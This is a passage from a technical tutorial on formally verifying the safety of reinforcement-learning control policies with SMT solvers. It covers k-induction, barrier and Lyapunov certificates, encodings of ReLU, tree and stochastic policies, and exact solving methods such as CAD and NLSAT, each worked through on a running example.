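The formula doesn't contain I, so the sequence need not start in an initial state. If the query is unsat, and a bounded check shows that the first k states of every run satisfy P, then P holds forever. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives the equivalent ∀ form for policies, in which P is a condition on the network's output.

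A small system with two variables shows how the extra history helps. Let x′ = y and y′ = x/2, with |x| and |y| both at most 1 initially, and let P be |x| ≤ 1. Ordinary induction fails because the state x = 0, y = 5 satisfies P, but the next x is 5. With k = 2, the query also requires |x| ≤ 1 after the first step. This x equals the starting y, which rules out y = 5. After the second step, x is half its starting value, so |x| ≤ 0.5 and the query is unsat, without the user having to supply a bound on y.

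On the running example, k-induction with P as |x| ≤ 1.5 fails for every k, because a run that starts slightly above the tipping point can stay below 1.5 for any number of steps and then exceed it. The sequence from 1.3 to 1.583 is the counterexample for k = 5. Thus k-induction can replace a missing condition that a few steps of history imply, but it fails when there is an unstable point inside the safe set, and that case requires a smaller C.

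Amir and colleagues built k-induction into whiRL 2.0, a tool for verifying learned policies. It alternates between bounded checks and k-induction queries, raising k until a bounded check is sat, a k-induction query is unsat, or time runs out. Their test cases come from computer networking and include Aurora, a policy that adjusts how fast a computer sends data. Aurora's neural network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units.

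For Aurora they proved properties of the form "eventually something good happens", such as an increase in the sending rate while network conditions stay excellent. If G marks the good states, the query is

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

Unsat means that any k consecutive states include at least one good state. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The proof that Aurora eventually lowers the rate under poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours, even though the network is tiny by current standards.

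### Reaching a goal and settling down

A reach-avoid property requires the system to enter a goal set G within k steps and to avoid the unsafe states until the horizon. For a deterministic closed loop, the claim is

∀ x₀ with I(x₀): (∃ t ≤ k: G(xₜ)) ∧ (∀ t ≤ k: ¬U(xₜ))

Its avoid part is the bounded check from above. The reach part seems to mix ∀ with ∃, but t has only k + 1 possible values, so its negation is an ordinary query for a run that misses the goal every time:

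∃ x₀, …, xₖ: I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

Suppose the running example starts in [−1, 1] and has to reach [−0.5, 0.5]. The slowest runs start at ±1, and the one from 1 is at 0.579 after four steps and 0.483 after five, so the query is sat for k = 4 and unsat for k = 5. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, the state can stay at 1 forever, because the undisturbed next state from x = 1 is 0.9 and a constant disturbance of 0.1 brings it back to 1. The interval [−1, 1] is still invariant, but this run never reaches the goal, so the query is sat for every k.

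With a disturbance, "reach" can also be defined in more than one way. The query above lets each run reach the goal at its own time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which, for each initial state, all possible runs must be in the goal at some common time. To refute this, a solver has to find several runs from one initial state such that, at each time, at least one of them is outside the goal. The paper's tool instead computes sets of reachable states forwards and backwards.

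To prove that the state settles at zero, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. The decrease condition on a region D is ∀ x ∈ D, x ≠ 0: V(x′) < V(x), and the query for a violation is

∃ x, x′: x ∈ D ∧ x ≠ 0 ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ V(x′) ≥ V(x)

With V(x) = x² and D = [−1.2, 1.2], this query is unsat in the running example. D is also the set where V is at most 1.44, so a run that starts in D stays there and converges to zero. The query needs the constraint x ≠ 0 because a system at its target stays there, so V stays at zero instead of decreasing.

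### Continuous time

A differential equation has no next state, so the conditions must use rates of change. If dx/dt = f(x), a function B(x) changes at the rate ∇B · f. To compute this rate, multiply the partial derivative of B with respect to each state variable by that variable's rate of change, then add the products. A barrier certificate B is at most zero on the initial states, positive on the unsafe states, and never increases along a trajectory. If f and B are polynomials, so is ∇B · f, and the query stays in nonlinear real arithmetic.

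Requiring ∇B · f ≤ 0 everywhere is often too strict, for the same reason as in discrete time. It is enough that B strictly decreases wherever it is zero, because a trajectory then can't cross from negative to positive values. The query is

∃ x: B(x) = 0 ∧ ∇B(x) · f(x) ≥ 0

In continuous time, the running example is dx/dt = x³ + u. If B(x) = x² − c² with c above 1, then B changes at a rate of 2c(c³ − 2) at x = ±c, which is negative exactly when c is below the cube root of 2. With c = 1.2, the rate is about −0.65, so the query is unsat.

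This proof assumes that the policy updates its action continuously. A digital controller holds the action between readings, so the conclusion can fail. With c = 1, the continuous condition also holds, since the rate at ±1 is −2. But if the state starts at 0.7 and the controller reads it once every 2 time units, the controller applies u = −1.4 for the whole period, and the state passes −1 after about 1.2 time units. Verification of a sampled policy should use the discrete queries, together with a bound on the state between samples.

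The strict inequality also matters. Suppose dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³. The only point with B = 0 is x = 0, and there the rate of change of B is 3x² = 0. A check that only required B to be "not increasing" at the boundary would accept this B, even though every trajectory that starts to the left of zero crosses it. The first derivative can't decide this case, so higher derivatives are needed. The second derivative of B along the trajectory is 6x, which is also zero at x = 0, and the third is 6. Since the first non-zero derivative is positive, the trajectory is about to enter the region where B is positive.

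The LZZ procedure, named after Liu, Zhan and Zhao, turns this reasoning into an exact test. When the dynamics are polynomial, these derivatives, called Lie derivatives, are also polynomials, and an algebraic computation bounds how many of them the test needs. The claim that a set defined by polynomial inequalities is invariant can then be written as a formula that an SMT solver can decide.

### Reducing differential equations to a finite search

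LZZ checks whether a proposed set is invariant. Semi-algebraic abstraction uses LZZ to build an invariant from smaller pieces. The user picks some polynomials, and their signs (negative, zero or positive) divide the state space into cells. Two neighbouring cells are connected if some trajectory passes directly from one to the other, and LZZ can decide this exactly. If no path of connected cells leads from the initial states to the unsafe ones, the system is safe, and the cells reachable from the initial states form an invariant.

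In the running example, the polynomials x − 1.2 and x + 1.2 give five cells: the two points ±1.2, the open interval between them, and the two outer regions. At 1.2 the state moves inwards at a speed of 0.272, so no trajectory goes from the middle cell to that point, and the same holds at −1.2. The search therefore ends immediately with the middle cell as the invariant. If ±1.3 replaces ±1.2, trajectories near the edge of the middle cell move outwards, and the search finds a path to the unsafe states. That path is spurious because no trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] leaves the cell. The result is "unknown", and the user has to try other polynomials.

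With m polynomials there can be up to 3ᵐ cells, and listing the possible transitions explicitly requires considering pairs of cells. *Implicit Semi-Algebraic Abstraction for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Mover, Cimatti and colleagues, CAV 2021) instead encodes all the transitions in a single formula, whose size grows linearly with the number of polynomials. A model checker built on the SMT solver MathSAT then uses this formula as the transition relation T of an ordinary discrete system and explores only the cells that matter to the proof.

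The method was tested on 90 polynomial systems from the theorem prover KeyMaera X. Each system was tried with two sets of polynomials, one made from the factors of the differential equations and a larger one that also included their Lie derivatives, which gave 180 problems, each with a 100-second limit. The new method proved 100 of them safe. An older algorithm, which lists the reachable cells one by one, proved 42, even when it could use the best of three solvers on each problem.

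The comparison with DWCL, an algorithm that first looks for and removes polynomials whose sign never changes, was much closer. Counting both proofs and "unknown" results, the new method finished 108 problems and DWCL finished 109 or 114, depending on its solver. The methods often succeeded on different problems, so running both is useful, but all of them failed on 38 of the 180 problems.

These benchmarks are polynomial equations without a neural policy. A ReLU policy gives the closed loop a different polynomial in each of the policy's linear regions, so the method would need a separate set of equations for each region and would have to track when a trajectory crosses between regions.

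## Encoding the policy

The transition formula T(x, x′) contains a constraint that links the action u to the state x, and the form of this constraint depends on the kind of policy. Some policies barely change the query, some multiply the cases the solver has to consider, and some can't be expressed in polynomial arithmetic.

### Formulas and decision trees

Substituting a linear policy such as u = −2x into the transition model removes u from the query and leaves x′ = 0.8x + 0.1x³. The same works for polynomial policies. For example, u = −2x − x³ cancels the cubic term of the running example and gives x′ = 0.8x, which shrinks every state. But the actuator in the example only allows actions between −2 and 2, and this policy exceeds that limit once |x| is above about 0.77. A real controller would clip the action, which splits the policy into cases. Substitution can also raise the degree of the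 model. If the model contains u², a policy of degree 3 makes that term degree 6.

A decision tree compares a state variable with a threshold at each internal node and ends in leaves that hold actions. Each leaf yields one case, which consists of the comparisons on the path to the leaf and the leaf's action. A tree with two leaves for the running example is

(x < 0 ∧ u = 2) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ u = −2)

This tree always pushes the state towards zero at full strength. The interval [−1, 1] is still an inductive invariant, since states from 0 to 1 move to states from −0.2 to 0.9, and the negative side mirrors this. But at x = 0 the tree pushes the state to −0.2, and the state then keeps moving back and forth across zero. So the tree is as safe as the network on this interval but, unlike the network, it isn't stable.

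### ReLU networks

Each ReLU unit y = relu(z) adds a two-way case to the query: on (y = z) or off (y = 0). The running policy, u = 2 − relu(2x + 2) + relu(2x − 2), has two units and therefore four combinations of on and off:

| First unit | Second unit | States | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < −1 | 2 |
| on | off | −1 ≤ x < 1 | −2x |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | −2 |
| off | on | none | – |

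The last combination would need x < −1 and x ≥ 1 at once.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for Aurora's 48 hidden units. Most of these combinations are impossible. If all units are in one layer, each switches at a single hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n items. For 48 units, this limit is 49 regions with one state variable and 213,053 with four. Further layers add more regions.

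Computing the range of each unit's input before calling the solver helps. On [−1, 1], the first unit's input lies between 0 and 4 and the second's between −4 and 0. Neither unit switches, so the policy is −2x and the query needs no cases. On [−1.2, 1.2], both units can switch, so the query must include both cases for each unit.

Mixed-integer solvers, which accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, need a different form. If z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 replaces the two cases:

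y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ Ub,  y ≤ z − L(1 − b)

For a ReLU with input z and output y, setting the binary variable b to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. *TTT* (2024), a paper on reachability for neural controllers, encodes a ReLU policy in a mixed-integer program in broadly this way. The dynamics must then be piecewise linear too, so the method first replaces every nonlinear term with piecewise-linear bounds.

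### Smooth activation functions

Many policies use tanh or the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead of ReLU. No finite set of polynomial constraints describes the graph of the sigmoid exactly, even over a short interval. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. Because e⁻ᶻ = (1 − σ)/σ, polynomial constraints that described σ would also describe the exponential function, which is impossible. The same is true of tanh, since tanh z = 2σ(2z) − 1.

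One can use a solver that has these functions built in, such as dReal, or one can bound them. Suppose the policy in the running example is u = −2 tanh x. On [−1, 1], the polynomial x − x³/3 differs from tanh x by at most 0.095. The query can therefore use

u = −2x + (2/3)x³ + e,  −0.19 ≤ e ≤ 0.19

The next state is then at most 0.967 + 0.019 = 0.986 in absolute value, so the interval is invariant, and the solver never has to deal with tanh. (The exact value from x = 1 is 0.948.)

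Verisig, a verification tool for sigmoid and tanh networks, represents the network exactly by replacing each neuron with a polynomial differential equation. The sigmoid satisfies such an equation because its derivative, σ(1 − σ), is a polynomial in σ. Verisig then passes the whole system to a reachability tool. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) note in *ReachNN* that this system can be prohibitively large and that the method excludes ReLU networks, which aren't differentiable.

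### Discrete and random actions

Many policies use a network to score each action in a short list, then take the action with the highest score. The query has one case per action, and each case requires that action's score to be at least as high as every other score. The two-leaf tree above can be written this way, with score x for the action −2 and score −x for the action 2.

At x = 0 both actions score zero. The query requires the chosen action's score to be at least as high as the other's, so it allows both actions there, which is sound whichever one the deployed code picks. If the query required a strictly higher score, it would allow no step from x = 0, and the solver would miss any violation that starts there.

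The scores can also come from a tree ensemble, which scores each action by summing the values from many trees. A case is then a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verified ensembles of up to 30 trees per action on planning and robotics tasks with linear dynamics. They put states in the same group if the states satisfy the same conditions from a list. For each pair of groups, they then use a solver to determine whether the policy can choose an action that leads from a state in one to a state in the other.

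Three solvers handled these queries: the SMT solver Z3, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and Veritas, which handles only tree ensembles. Veritas searches for a box of states that lies inside a single leaf of every tree and on which the chosen action has the highest score. It was at least ten times faster than the other two on all but the smallest tasks. However, Veritas accepts only box constraints, so Jain and colleagues had to express all other constraints as extra trees that lower an action's score when a constraint fails. The number of these trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint.

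A stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. If the safety property must always hold, the encoding needs a separate case for every action with a probability above zero. Checking only the most likely action can give the wrong result. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked a policy for Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall under falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, and 1 when it drew actions at random as trained. The full check of the stochastic policy took 22 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes for the check of the most likely actions. In two other games, both checks found the same probability of reaching the goal or colliding.

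Gross and Spieker multiply the policy's probability of choosing an action by the model's probability that the action leads to a given next state. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching B. Their method builds every reachable state one by one, so it needs discrete states and actions. For continuous states, they point to work by Bacci and Parker that groups states into regions and gives each action a range of probabilities in each region.

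Policies with continuous actions usually add normally distributed noise, which makes every action possible. These actions cannot all be safe, because the action 2 at x = 1 moves the state to 1.3, but the probability of failure can still be bounded. Suppose the policy chooses the action −2x + e inside [−1, 1], where e has standard deviation 0.25. Noise of magnitude up to 1 changes the next state by up to 0.1, the largest change that is certain to keep the state in the interval. Larger noise occurs with a probability of about 0.00006 per step, so over 1,000 steps the state leaves the interval with a probability of at most about 6%. Switching the noise off after training makes the policy deterministic and avoids the problem.

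### VIPER

Because a small tree produces so few cases, Bastani and colleagues verify a tree distilled from the network. Their distillation method is called VIPER.

VIPER fits a decision tree to the network's actions with a method that builds on DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm. DAgger runs the current tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the network's action, adds these pairs to the data and fits a new tree. The data therefore include states that the tree reaches by mistake, which may be missing from recorded runs of the network. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

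VIPER extends DAgger by weighting each state. It uses the network's Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. The gap between the values of the best and worst actions measures how much reward a mistake can lose in that state, and VIPER samples training states in proportion to this gap. Bastani and colleagues show why counting mistakes isn't enough with a small problem in which a policy that copies the expert in all but one state earns no reward, while a policy that disagrees with the expert almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

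The Atari game has no available transition model, so the safety proof covers a toy version whose five state variables describe the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The ball bounces off the walls of a field 30 wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the paddle isn't there when the ball reaches the bottom. A network learned to play this version perfectly for 250 steps, and VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

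The property to prove was that a ball in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for the ball to go down and up again. The same argument applies after each return, so a proof for 40 steps covers unlimited time. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, the query needs only linear arithmetic.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the field, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. This fault had not shown up in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs from the counterexample. One adds a node at the top of the tree that chooses a better action in that region, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

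The second proof concerns cart-pole, with a network trained to drive the cart to the right without dropping the pole. A tree with one comparison and two leaves earned the maximum reward. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but this proof covers much less than the one for toy Pong. It holds for only ten steps of a 200-step episode, from starting values within 0.05 of zero. It also uses a linear approximation of the dynamics, and the query does not include the approximation error.

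The third check used polynomial dynamics, the degree-5 Taylor approximation of cart-pole, and tested whether the system settles at the upright position. Neither the tree nor the network that VIPER distilled it from was stable, although both had earned a perfect reward, which only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore distilled a new tree from a different teacher, a controller computed from the model using control theory. The new tree again had three nodes, but each leaf held a linear function of the state.

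To verify it, they searched for a Lyapunov function with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In 3.9 seconds, this produced a region of stability that includes every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of zero. Checking states one small cell at a time took more than ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

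The calculation uses only the linear function in the leaf that contains the upright position. Bastani and colleagues take the region of stability to be the part of the computed region inside that leaf. This isn't enough in general, because a run could cross into another leaf before it settles. The argument holds if a whole level set of the Lyapunov function fits inside the leaf, since no run leaves such a set.

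Later work has extended the cart-pole check to many more steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tracks boxes of reachable states instead of calling an SMT solver. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of states, so the method can split the reachable boxes exactly along the leaf boundaries and apply one constant action to each piece. The trees were trained directly with reinforcement learning, not by imitating a neural network, and were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average. When a check fails, the method traces the failure back up to ten steps and trains the tree from the states it finds there. This raised the average to at least 92.7 steps.

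None of the trees with a nearly maximal reward was provably safe for the full 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. Some of these trees may be safe for longer than the check could prove, because the boxes include states the system cannot reach, and these can cause spurious failures. On a second task, a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, training on counterexamples turned a policy that failed the check into a provably successful one in 53 of 60 runs.

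### Replacing the network with a polynomial

A polynomial can also stand in for the network. On a bounded set X of states, one needs a polynomial P and a number ε such that the policy's action differs from P(x) by at most ε for every x in X. The query then replaces the policy with

u = P(x) + e,  −ε ≤ e ≤ ε

This encoding needs no case splits, however many units the network has. The network's true action always satisfies the constraint, so an unsat result also holds for the network itself.

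Huang and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials, which they build from the network's outputs on a regular grid. For one state variable, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d for a policy π is

P(x) = Σ π(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,  summed over k = 0, …, d

For the running policy on [−1.2, 1.2], the degree-3 approximation is P(x) = −1.75x + 0.058x³. Its largest error is 0.308, at the kinks x = ±1. From x = 1.2 the real policy leads to 1.1728, which leaves room for an error of 0.0272 in the next state, or 0.272 in the action. The approximation's largest error exceeds this margin, and the proof fails with a spurious counterexample. A degree-5 approximation reduces the largest error to 0.259, which is within the margin, and the solver returns unsat.

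The error bound also needs a proof. Huang and colleagues give two bounds, both of which rely on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change. One follows from the theory of Bernstein polynomials. The other comes from sampling the error at many points and using the Lipschitz constant to limit the error between them. In the example, the policy and the polynomial both have slopes of at most 2, so their difference changes by at most 4 per unit of x. Samples 0.01 apart leave every state within 0.005 of a sample and add 0.02 to the bound. This raises the bound to 0.279, and the proof fails again. Samples 0.001 apart add only 0.002, which is small enough for the proof to succeed.

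The number of points in these grids grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 5 in each of six variables requires 46,656 evaluations of the network, and the grid used to sample the error is usually much finer.

ReachNN handles any network with a finite Lipschitz constant, including networks that mix activation functions. Sherlock, an earlier tool, handles only ReLU networks. It fits a piecewise polynomial by regression and then bounds the error, which shrinks as the number of pieces or the degree increases. Huang and colleagues report that ReachNN's approximations were about as tight as those of Sherlock and Verisig, and sometimes tighter, but took longer to compute.

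A higher degree isn't always better than a good choice of bound. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) encloses the network between linear functions of the state and combines these with polynomial dynamics. On [−1.2, 1.2], the running policy satisfies

(−2 − 20x)/11 ≤ u ≤ (2 − 20x)/11

The upper line touches the policy at x = 1.2, where the proof has the smallest margin. The next state is therefore at most 1.1728, the same as for the real policy, so the proof succeeds with the two straight lines, although it failed with the cubic. Finding the largest next state is still a polynomial optimisation problem, which can be NP-hard according to the paper.

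Xie and Alanwar approximate each activation function separately instead of the whole network, and then combine the polynomials layer by layer. They compare three kinds of polynomial for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]:

| Degree | Taylor error | Bernstein error | Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

Raising the degree of the Taylor polynomial makes the approximation worse, because the series converges only up to the nearest point in the complex plane where the sigmoid becomes infinite. For a series centered at zero, that distance is π, so the series diverges at 4. If the policy switches more sharply, the distance shrinks in proportion. A Chebyshev polynomial doesn't have this limit because it is fitted to the whole interval rather than a single point.

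The Chebyshev version's advantage is much smaller in a closed loop. On published benchmarks with sigmoid and tanh controllers, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the property, and their results agreed to eight digits. A difference appeared only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set. On TORA, a benchmark with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed at about 76 times the published size and the Chebyshev version at about 102 times. On most of their other systems, the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 5% to 22% larger. The Taylor version can also handle the larger sets if they are split, which took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs in their tests. They measured no difference for a ReLU controller.

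### Substitute or original

A tree or other substitute is usually far cheaper to verify. Jain and colleagues proved some of their tree ensembles safe within seconds, while the check of the neural teacher exceeded a 12-hour limit. Bastani and colleagues compared how quickly one can find the smallest change to a state that changes the policy's action in Atari Pong. This took less than three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. (Reluplex dates from 2017, and network verifiers have become much faster since.)

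A decision tree and the neural network it was trained to imitate can differ in safety, and either one may be the safer policy. The counterexample that Z3 found in toy Pong affected the tree but not the original network, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. In one robot navigation task of Jain and colleagues, the neural teacher could drive into a wall, whereas the trees turned away at the last step and were provably safe. Nothing in the training had encouraged this difference. If someone had verified the trees and then deployed the network, the robot could still have hit a wall, even though the proof was correct.

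Most of the ensembles chose the same action as their teacher in nearly all sampled states, but the gap remains because a single disagreement in the wrong state is enough to cause a collision.

The simplest solution is to deploy the substitute, so that the proof applies to the policy that runs. The substitute must then perform well enough. For most of the planning tasks, the ensembles earned about as much reward as their teachers. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but with 9,757 nodes it was no longer small. Another option is to keep the network and use the verified substitute as a shield.

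If the network has to run alone, the proof must include a bound on how far its actions differ from the substitute's, as with the polynomials. A constant bound is often too loose when the substitute's action jumps. In the running example, the two-leaf tree outputs −2 just above zero, where the network outputs almost 0. An error bound of 2 allows the next state to move by an extra 0.2, twice the margin available in [−1, 1]. But the two policies differ by only 2 − 2|x|, which is zero at the ends of the interval. With this bound in the query, the next state is again at most 0.9 in absolute value, so the tree's proof also holds for the network.

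## Solvers that decide polynomial constraints exactly

An encoded query is a set of polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The "or" comes from ReLU units, tree leaves and the different ways to leave the safe set. An SMT solver picks an alternative at each "or" and then decides whether any real numbers satisfy all the chosen constraints. The methods below don't round, so their sat and unsat answers are exact, whereas a sat answer from dReal allows each constraint a small error.

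### Logic and arithmetic

Most SMT solvers split this work between two components. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, treats each constraint as one such variable and picks a set of constraints that would make the formula true. A theory solver then checks whether real numbers can satisfy the whole set. If they can, the query is sat. If not, the theory solver returns a conflict clause, which states that certain constraints in the set cannot all hold. The SAT solver adds this clause to the formula and picks another set. When no sets remain, the query is unsat.

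In the running example's one-step query for the set C = [−1.3, 1.3], each of the policy's two ReLU units is on or off, and the next state leaves C at the top or at the bottom, which makes eight combinations. The SAT solver might first propose the impossible pair, with the first unit off and the second on, and an exit at the top. The units' constraints already contradict each other, so the conflict clause needs to mention only the units, and it also rules out an exit at the bottom with the same pair. Short conflict clauses save work because they rule out more combinations; a clause that also mentioned the exit would have ruled out only one.

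Next the SAT solver might propose that both units are on and the state leaves at the bottom. Then x ≥ 1 and x′ = 0.1x³ + x − 0.2, so x′ is at least 0.9 and cannot be below −1.3. If the third proposal has both units on and the state leaving at the top, the constraints have a solution, but finding it requires a method for polynomials.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The first usable one was cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins published in 1975. CAD cuts the space of all variable values into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the query changes sign within a cell. All points in a cell satisfy the same constraints, so the solver only has to test one point per cell.

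With a single variable, the cuts are the roots of the polynomials. In the third proposal, x lies between 1 and 1.3, and the next state exceeds 1.3 when 0.1x³ + x − 1.5 is positive. This polynomial has one real root, at about 1.2869. Together with the ends of the range, it gives five cells to test:

| Cell | Sample | 0.1x³ + x − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 < x < 1.2869 | 1.2 | −0.127 |
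| x = 1.2869… | the root itself | 0 |
| 1.2869 < x < 1.3 | 1.295 | 0.012 |
| x = 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.020 |

The sample 1.295 leads to 1.3122, which is outside C, so the query is sat.

For C = [−1.2, 1.2], the polynomial is 0.1x³ + x − 1.4. Its only real root is about 1.2189, which is above 1.2, so the range has three cells: the point 1, the open interval from 1 to 1.2, and the point 1.2. The polynomial is negative at a sample from each cell, and these three evaluations are enough to show that no state between 1 and 1.2 leaves C at the top.

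The root near 1.2869 is irrational, and rounding it could put a sample in the wrong cell, so the solver stores it exactly, as it does the tipping point. It narrows the interval around the root whenever a comparison needs more precision.

With several variables, CAD eliminates one variable at a time. Suppose the next state stays in the query as a variable y:

1 ≤ x ≤ 1.3,  y = 0.1x³ + x − 0.2,  y > 1.3

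The projection step removes y and records the values of x at which the arrangement of curves above x changes. Here the cubic curve crosses the line y = 1.3 where 0.1x³ + x − 1.5 = 0. The resultant of the two original polynomials marks such crossings, and here it is the cubic in that equation. Its root and the points 1 and 1.3 divide the x line into seven cells.

The lifting step picks a sample x from each of these cells and finds the roots in y above it. At x = 1.295, the line is at y = 1.3 and the curve is at y = 1.3122, so they divide the y values into five cells. The solver tests one y from each and finds that 1.3122 satisfies all the constraints. The full decomposition has 33 cells, with five above each of six x cells and three above the remaining one, the root where the line and the curve meet.

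The number of points on a curve above x can also change where the curve crosses no other. The circle x² + y² = 1 has two points above every x between −1 and 1, one above each of ±1, and none elsewhere. The discriminant of its polynomial, 4(1 − x²), is zero exactly where this number changes, at ±1. The resulting decomposition has 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 cells and is the introductory example in *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh, 2026). Projection also has to keep leading coefficients, because a root can go to infinity where they are zero, as y = 1/x does at x = 0. With three or more variables, the solver repeats the projection until one variable is left, then lifts back up one variable at a time.

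The columns of cells also make CAD suitable for queries with an inner ∀, such as whether any action can keep the state in C. The solver searches for an x cell where every cell stacked above it meets the condition.

### NLSAT

A full CAD computes many cells that don't affect the answer. NLSAT, which Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2012, picks values first and computes a cell only when a choice fails. It also uses a single search, which alternates between deciding which constraints are true and assigning values to the real variables, in place of a separate SAT solver and theory solver.

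Suppose NLSAT assigns x = 1 in the query above. Then y would have to equal 0.9 and also exceed 1.3, so the search is stuck. The reason for the failure applies to many other values of x, because the curve stays below the line until they cross at 1.2869. NLSAT finds this crossing by projecting only the two polynomials involved in the conflict. It then learns the lemma

y ≠ 0.1x³ + x − 0.2  ∨  y ≤ 1.3  ∨  x ≥ 1.2869…

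where the last constraint refers to the exact root. That constraint did not occur in the original query, and it removes a whole cell of bad values instead of the single value 1. If the next choice is x = 1.3, then y is 1.3197 and the search ends with sat.

For C = [−1.2, 1.2], the first failure at x = 1 excludes every x below 1.2189. This covers the whole range from 1 to 1.2, so the proof needs one sample instead of the three needed with CAD.

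The lemma is the "explanation" of the conflict, and single cell construction computes it. Promies, Nalbach and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method in *More is Less* with the inside of a circle, x₁² + x₂² < 1. Choosing x₁ = 2 turns the constraint into x₂² < −3, which no real number satisfies. The constraint becomes unsatisfiable at x₁ = 1, so the lemma excludes all values above 1.

NLSAT always terminates because repeatedly projecting a query's polynomials can produce only finitely many new ones. The search can therefore generate only finitely many lemmas, even though the variables range over infinitely many values.

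### Cylindrical coverings

Cylindrical algebraic coverings also start from sample values, but they leave the Boolean search to a separate SAT solver. The covering method receives a list of constraints that must all hold, and it collects intervals where they cannot all hold, stopping when the intervals cover the entire real line.

Babatunde and colleagues work through a query with three constraints:

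y > x + 1,  y > 1 − x,  y < 0

At x = 0, the constraints y > x + 1 and y < 0 become y > 1 and y < 0. The first excludes every y up to 1 and the second excludes every y from 0 upwards, so the excluded intervals cover the whole y line. The boundaries y = x + 1 and y = 0 meet at x = −1, so the same two constraints contradict each other for every x above −1. The method records (−∞, −1] as the part of the x line that it has not yet ruled out.

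At x = −3, the constraint y > 1 − x requires y > 4, which again contradicts y < 0. The lines y = 1 − x and y = 0 meet at x = 1, so the contradiction holds for every x below 1. The two x intervals together cover the real line, so the query is unsat. The proof used four cells, two y intervals above each of the two x intervals, whereas the full CAD for these polynomials has 43.

The intervals overlap between −1 and 1, so the method does not need to check the boundary points separately. This saves time when the boundaries are irrational, because calculating with exact roots is slow.

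On the running example, coverings and NLSAT rule out the same range of x for the same reason. However, NLSAT stores each explanation as a lemma, which it can reuse after changing its Boolean choices. The covering method keeps its intervals only for the current list of constraints and then passes a conflict clause to the SAT solver. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) say in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* that this reduces the bookkeeping.

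### Incremental linearisation

Linear constraints are much easier to solve than polynomial ones, so incremental linearisation replaces each product with a new variable that at first doesn't have to equal the product. A linear solver looks for a solution, and the method checks it by carrying out the multiplications. If the solution fails this check, the method adds linear constraints that hold for the product but rule out that solution, and tries again.

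For C = [−1.2, 1.2], let p stand for x³. The constraints become

1 ≤ x ≤ 1.2,  0.1p + x > 1.4

The linear solver could return x = 1.2 and p = 10. But the cube of 1.2 is 1.728, and with that value the left side of the inequality is only 1.3728. The straight line from the origin to (1.2, 1.728) lies on or above the cubic curve over this range, so the method can add the valid constraint that p ≤ 1.44x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.2. Then 0.1p + x is at most 1.144x, which is at most 1.3728, and the linear solver returns unsat.

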